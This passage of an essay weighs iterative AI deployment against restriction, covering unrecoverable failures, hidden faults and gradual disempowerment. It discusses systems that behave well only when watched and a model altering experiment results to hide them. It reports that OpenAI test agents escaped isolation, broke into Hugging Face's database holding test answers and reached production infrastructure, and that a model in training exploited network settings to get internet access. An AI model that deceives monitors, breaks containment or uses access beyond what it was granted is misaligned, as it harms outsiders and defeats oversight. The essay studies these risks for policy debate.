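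Few repairs are that reliable. In one version of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, harm may become manageable over time, for example through new laws or safety research, but deploying at a larger scale never speeds this up and may slow it down. Waiting then has a second advantage, because it leaves time to find a remedy before the problem grows. This assumption fits Waymo poorly, since it can update its software remotely, but it fits better where a repair means retraining staff in thousands of separate hospitals.

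## Harms that cannot safely be learned about through use

The sixth premise, that learning from use prevents more harm than it causes, is easiest to accept for something like a misread X-ray. The harm is limited, the hospital can usually find out about it, and the patient at least chose to come. The premise is harder to accept when a failure might be too large to recover from, when people might never notice it, when losses build up over decades, or when the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

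### Failures too large to repeat

In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that humanity will probably survive if this process also works for advanced AI. If AI did kill everyone, it would most likely be because the process had failed, so he thinks people worried about extinction should concentrate on how it could fail. For example, AI might improve so suddenly that its developers had to get the design right the first time, or a system might behave well in order to deceive them.

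In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on extinction risk from AI, accepts that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems whose failures kill nobody. But he argues that they will eventually run a system powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong, and that they must succeed on this "first critical try" because nobody would be left to correct a mistake.

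Gradual progress doesn't remove the risk of an unrecoverable failure. As an invented example, suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing one. If the lessons from each release halve the risk of the next, the total risk never rises above about 2%. But if each model would otherwise be twice as dangerous as the last, those lessons only offset the increase. The risk then stays at 1% per release, and 50 releases carry a total risk of about 40%. Learning therefore has to reduce the risk faster than new models increase it.

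David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, then resigned and published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic in October 2026. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he writes that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. He also writes that "the time for trial and error is over", but that statement begins "If this is the situation", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

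Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's error can't cause a catastrophe. But airlines became safer partly by learning from crashes such as TWA's in 1974, which they could do because the rest of the industry survived each one. Robinson's case therefore depends on an AI failure not being survivable in the same way. The recent incidents he cites at OpenAI were serious, but the company was able to investigate them and change its methods.

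OpenAI's main answer is that progress is continuous. In a 2025 statement, it accepts that failures could range up to an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". But it considers the steady improvement of models an advantage for safety, because people can get used to each improvement and report problems before the next. This argument depends on something close to the assumption that small failures will warn of large ones, which OpenAI doesn't explicitly state.

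The claim is plausible for many problems. A model that tends to ignore restrictions will probably ignore some minor ones first. But a steady improvement in ability can cause a sudden jump in harm. If a cyberattack takes ten steps, an AI agent that can complete only nine may do little damage, while a slightly better one could carry out the whole attack.

OpenAI also says it doesn't wait for harm before acting. Responding to Robinson, a spokesperson said the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capabilities. For a model with "Critical" capabilities, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI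 has no plans to release it.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed checks during training as well. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case like those that nuclear and aviation companies prepare, but OpenAI describes this as an aspiration because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

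On November 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage of a model's life. OpenAI contains models in isolated computer environments during research, tests and closely monitors them during internal deployment, and guards against misuse once the public has access. The company expects safety cases to slow its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has built a "control room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

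Two weeks later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports their argument that even a system with the right goals could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. They did not specify how to enforce the limits.

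These policies incorporate much of Robinson's argument, because they require evidence of safety before the next step instead of repairs after it. They also fit some earlier defences of iteration, such as Mowshowitz's, which was conditional on developers using it to work out when to stop. But even sympathetic writers doubt that careful steps would be enough at the highest levels of capability. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response to Wentworth, explores whether developers could start with a system that mostly accepts correction and work towards one that fully does. Its author still thinks trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and probably fail.

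Yudkowsky's argument supports limiting how capable models become and how developers run them, but it gives little support to a law like Assembly Bill 1979. A system that reads X-rays by itself could injure many patients, but it is hard to see how its misreadings could cause extinction. Keeping it out of hospitals also wouldn't stop a developer from training a far more dangerous model in its own data centre.

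### Failures that do not show

Suppose a developer starts with the estimates in the middle column, then watches the system closely through a long period of use and finds no fault. A system that behaves well only while people are watching would produce the same records as a safe one.

| Possibility | Estimate before use | Estimate after a long, clean record |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | 70% | 87.5% |
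| It has faults that show when people watch | 20% | Almost 0% |
| It has faults that appear only when nobody is watching | 10% | 12.5% |

The clean record is useful because it lowers the total chance of a fault from 30% to 12.5%. But it raises the chance of a hidden fault, and watching the system for another ten years would not reduce that chance. The 3/n rule is falsely reassuring here because it assumes that someone would have noticed a failure.

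This can happen even when a system doesn't intend to deceive. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some faults but also stop the software from reporting others, so the customers are no better off. Wentworth thinks training AI on human ratings has a similar effect, because it removes the faults that raters notice and can favour those they overlook. On this view, the repairs that the second premise relies on can hide failures.

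He calls this training method "uniquely terrible", which seems too strong. The method can fix some problems while hiding others, and the balance may vary between models. For example, users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but establishing how chatbots were affecting people in mental health crises took much longer.

People can also miss a danger because nobody thinks to look for it. Wentworth imagines an AI system that designs a cheap fusion generator for home use. The generator works perfectly, and people share the plans around the world. Nobody has asked whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb, and years of successful use would not answer that question. Asking an AI system for a list of the right questions would help only if people could check its answers.

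Supporters of deployment can reply that real use has an advantage over tests here. Models are fairly good at telling the two apart, so a model may show faults in real use that it doesn't show in tests. A hospital could let a system read 100,000 X-rays and then have radiologists check a random 5,000. If the system did something wrong once in every thousand cases, the sample would have more than a 99% chance of including at least one of those cases. This works only if the system can't predict which cases the radiologists will check, and if they can recognise the fault.

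Both conditions are easier to meet for a model that reads X-rays than for one that helps build its own successor. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the fear that a model helping to build its successor could alter a few numbers in an experiment or hide an inconvenient result. Researchers would struggle to notice, because they run experiments when they don't already know the answer.

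According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve, and it wants the ability to monitor a model to be the main test for passing the first of its proposed limits. It is also giving outside organisations access to its systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of these organisations, Apollo Research, will study whether models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions" and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

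Robinson, quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, wants new science that can ensure models make safe choices "when we aren't looking". He would require it before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. Finding hidden faults depends more on better detection methods than on the amount of use, and until those methods exist, restricting deployment prevents little learning about safety.

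### Slow losses of skill and influence

Some harms are visible in principle but appear only after people have reorganised their lives around the technology. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's brains, as became clear only after decades of widespread use. He somewhat overstates how hidden the danger was. Workers making the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924, and public health experts warned at the time about slower effects on everyone else. But he is right that a short trial of the fuel could not have measured those slower effects.

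With AI, people might slowly lose influence. Wentworth quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who worries that institutions will use AI to pursue whatever they can easily measure. A police force, for instance, might reduce complaints and make people feel safer by hiding its own failures. People would correct such problems for a while, but the corrections would become too complicated to manage. Christiano thinks there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

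In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the related point that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do more of this work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A government that raised most of its money from AI companies, for example, would depend less on its citizens' cooperation.

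People could lose influence even if no AI system fails or seeks power. Each company or government may replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better and because competitors are doing the same. The loss can also spread from the economy to politics, since companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to influence the laws that would have protected those workers. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose so much influence that they couldn't get it back.

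The argument's claim about how far the process would go is speculative. Voters and courts can act before a government stops needing them, and people can leave companies or places that treat them badly. But these protections have worked against human institutions, and they depend on people still having votes, money or skills that somebody needs.

Some lawmakers might require a human role in certain tasks to preserve people's skills and influence. Evidence that AI becomes more reliable with use doesn't refute the case for this requirement. It may strengthen it, because as an AI system improves, people practise the task less often and defer to the system more readily.

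A mandate can still fail to achieve this, because a radiologist who approves everything an AI system suggests may lose her skill even though she keeps her job title. California's rule on dismissals is better designed because it requires a person to look for other evidence before acting on a system's output. A hospital could do something similar by having radiologists record their own reading before they see the system's.

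The reply is that people may discover these losses of skill only through use. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths called adenomas. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28% of these procedures before the change and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but it gives hospitals a reason to check for lost skills that a laboratory test of the software's accuracy would not have given them.

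However, the researchers could find the decline only because doctors still did some colonoscopies without AI, so there was something to compare. Restrictions can therefore help people learn about slow harms. If a state keeps AI out of a role for ten years, researchers can compare the skills of its professionals with those of professionals in a state that allows it. Both states would need to keep similar records, and researchers would have to start measuring before the skills changed.

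Kulveit and colleagues want better measurements of how much influence people retain. Without such measurements, a government could deploy AI widely for twenty years and learn that it does the work well, but little about whether people were losing influence.

### People who never agreed to the experiment

Even a modest harm raises a further problem if the person harmed had no say. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Like Collingridge, he starts from the difficulty that nobody can foresee all of a technology's effects. He then adapts principles from medical ethics into 16 conditions for judging whether such an experiment is acceptable.

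The argument for deployment already depends on several of these conditions. The experiment should be the only reasonable way to get the knowledge, and the experimenter should monitor the results, contain the risks, expand deliberately and be able to stop. Other conditions concern fairness. People exposed to the risks should know about them, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people need extra protection, and the experimenter should reverse any harm or compensate for harm that cannot be reversed.

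Van de Poel asks for approval by a democratically legitimate body, along with the other protections. He doesn't require consent from every individual, because one person could then block a new power station or bridge. The school buses in Austin show why approval isn't enough by itself. Texas had allowed driverless cars, but the children crossing the road couldn't opt out, and their school district said Waymo had refused its request for a daily pause.

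Tests before release, which critics of deployment often recommend to avoid such impositions, can also harm outside companies. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their usual safeguards removed. The models included versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. According to Transformer, they escaped from their isolated environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test.

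During a test, hundreds of agents coordinated and got into production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service. Sam Altman called it OpenAI's "most severe" incident so far, according to Asianet Newsable.

The test compares badly with a careful pilot of an unsupervised X-ray reader on van de Poel's conditions.

| Condition | A careful X-ray pilot | OpenAI's cyberattack test |
|---|---|---|
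| Contain the risks | Cap the number of patients and check their X-rays the next day | The agents broke out of their environment |
| Inform the people exposed | Tell patients that no radiologist will read the X-ray first | Hugging Face had no warning |
| Let them withdraw | Offer the usual service to anyone who declines | Hugging Face had no opportunity to decline |
| Be able to stop | Return the work to radiologists | OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers about a week after the attack |

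Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aircraft crashing onto people who weren't passengers during a test flight. Hugging Face was in a worse position than most users of a faulty product, who chose it and can stop using it.

The law may not have required OpenAI to tell the authorities about the attack. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, thought it would probably not count as a reportable incident under California's Senate Bill 53 or similar laws in New York and Illinois. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. No court has tested that allegation yet.

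OpenAI learned from the attack. It immediately paused some research, and it says that meeting its new security standards has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It rebuilt its training environments with several layers of isolation and no live internet connection. On September 20, a model in training used a weakness in the network settings to get limited internet access anyway. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

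This sequence fits the first premise, because a realistic test exposed weaknesses that OpenAI had missed. It also shows that testing a model can harm outsiders even when the public has no access to it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quotes OpenAI as saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capabilities. If a restriction on release led the company to do more of its testing internally, third parties could be just as exposed, unless rules also covered how it ran the tests.

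Restrictions also impose risks on people without their agreement. A pedestrian never agreed to share the road with drunk drivers, and if driverless cars hit fewer people, a city that bans them puts her in more danger. A patient who dies because no radiologist was available at night did not consent to the shortage. Van de Poel's conditions also include whether an experiment is likely to benefit society, so they don't automatically favour keeping AI out.

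They do rule out adding up harm without considering who suffers it. Suppose a pilot injures 5 people and the resulting fixes prevent 50 later injuries. The sixth premise holds, but the 5 people would still have a fair complaint if they had no warning, no way to refuse and no compensation. The hospital or company running the pilot could have dealt with much of that complaint beforehand.
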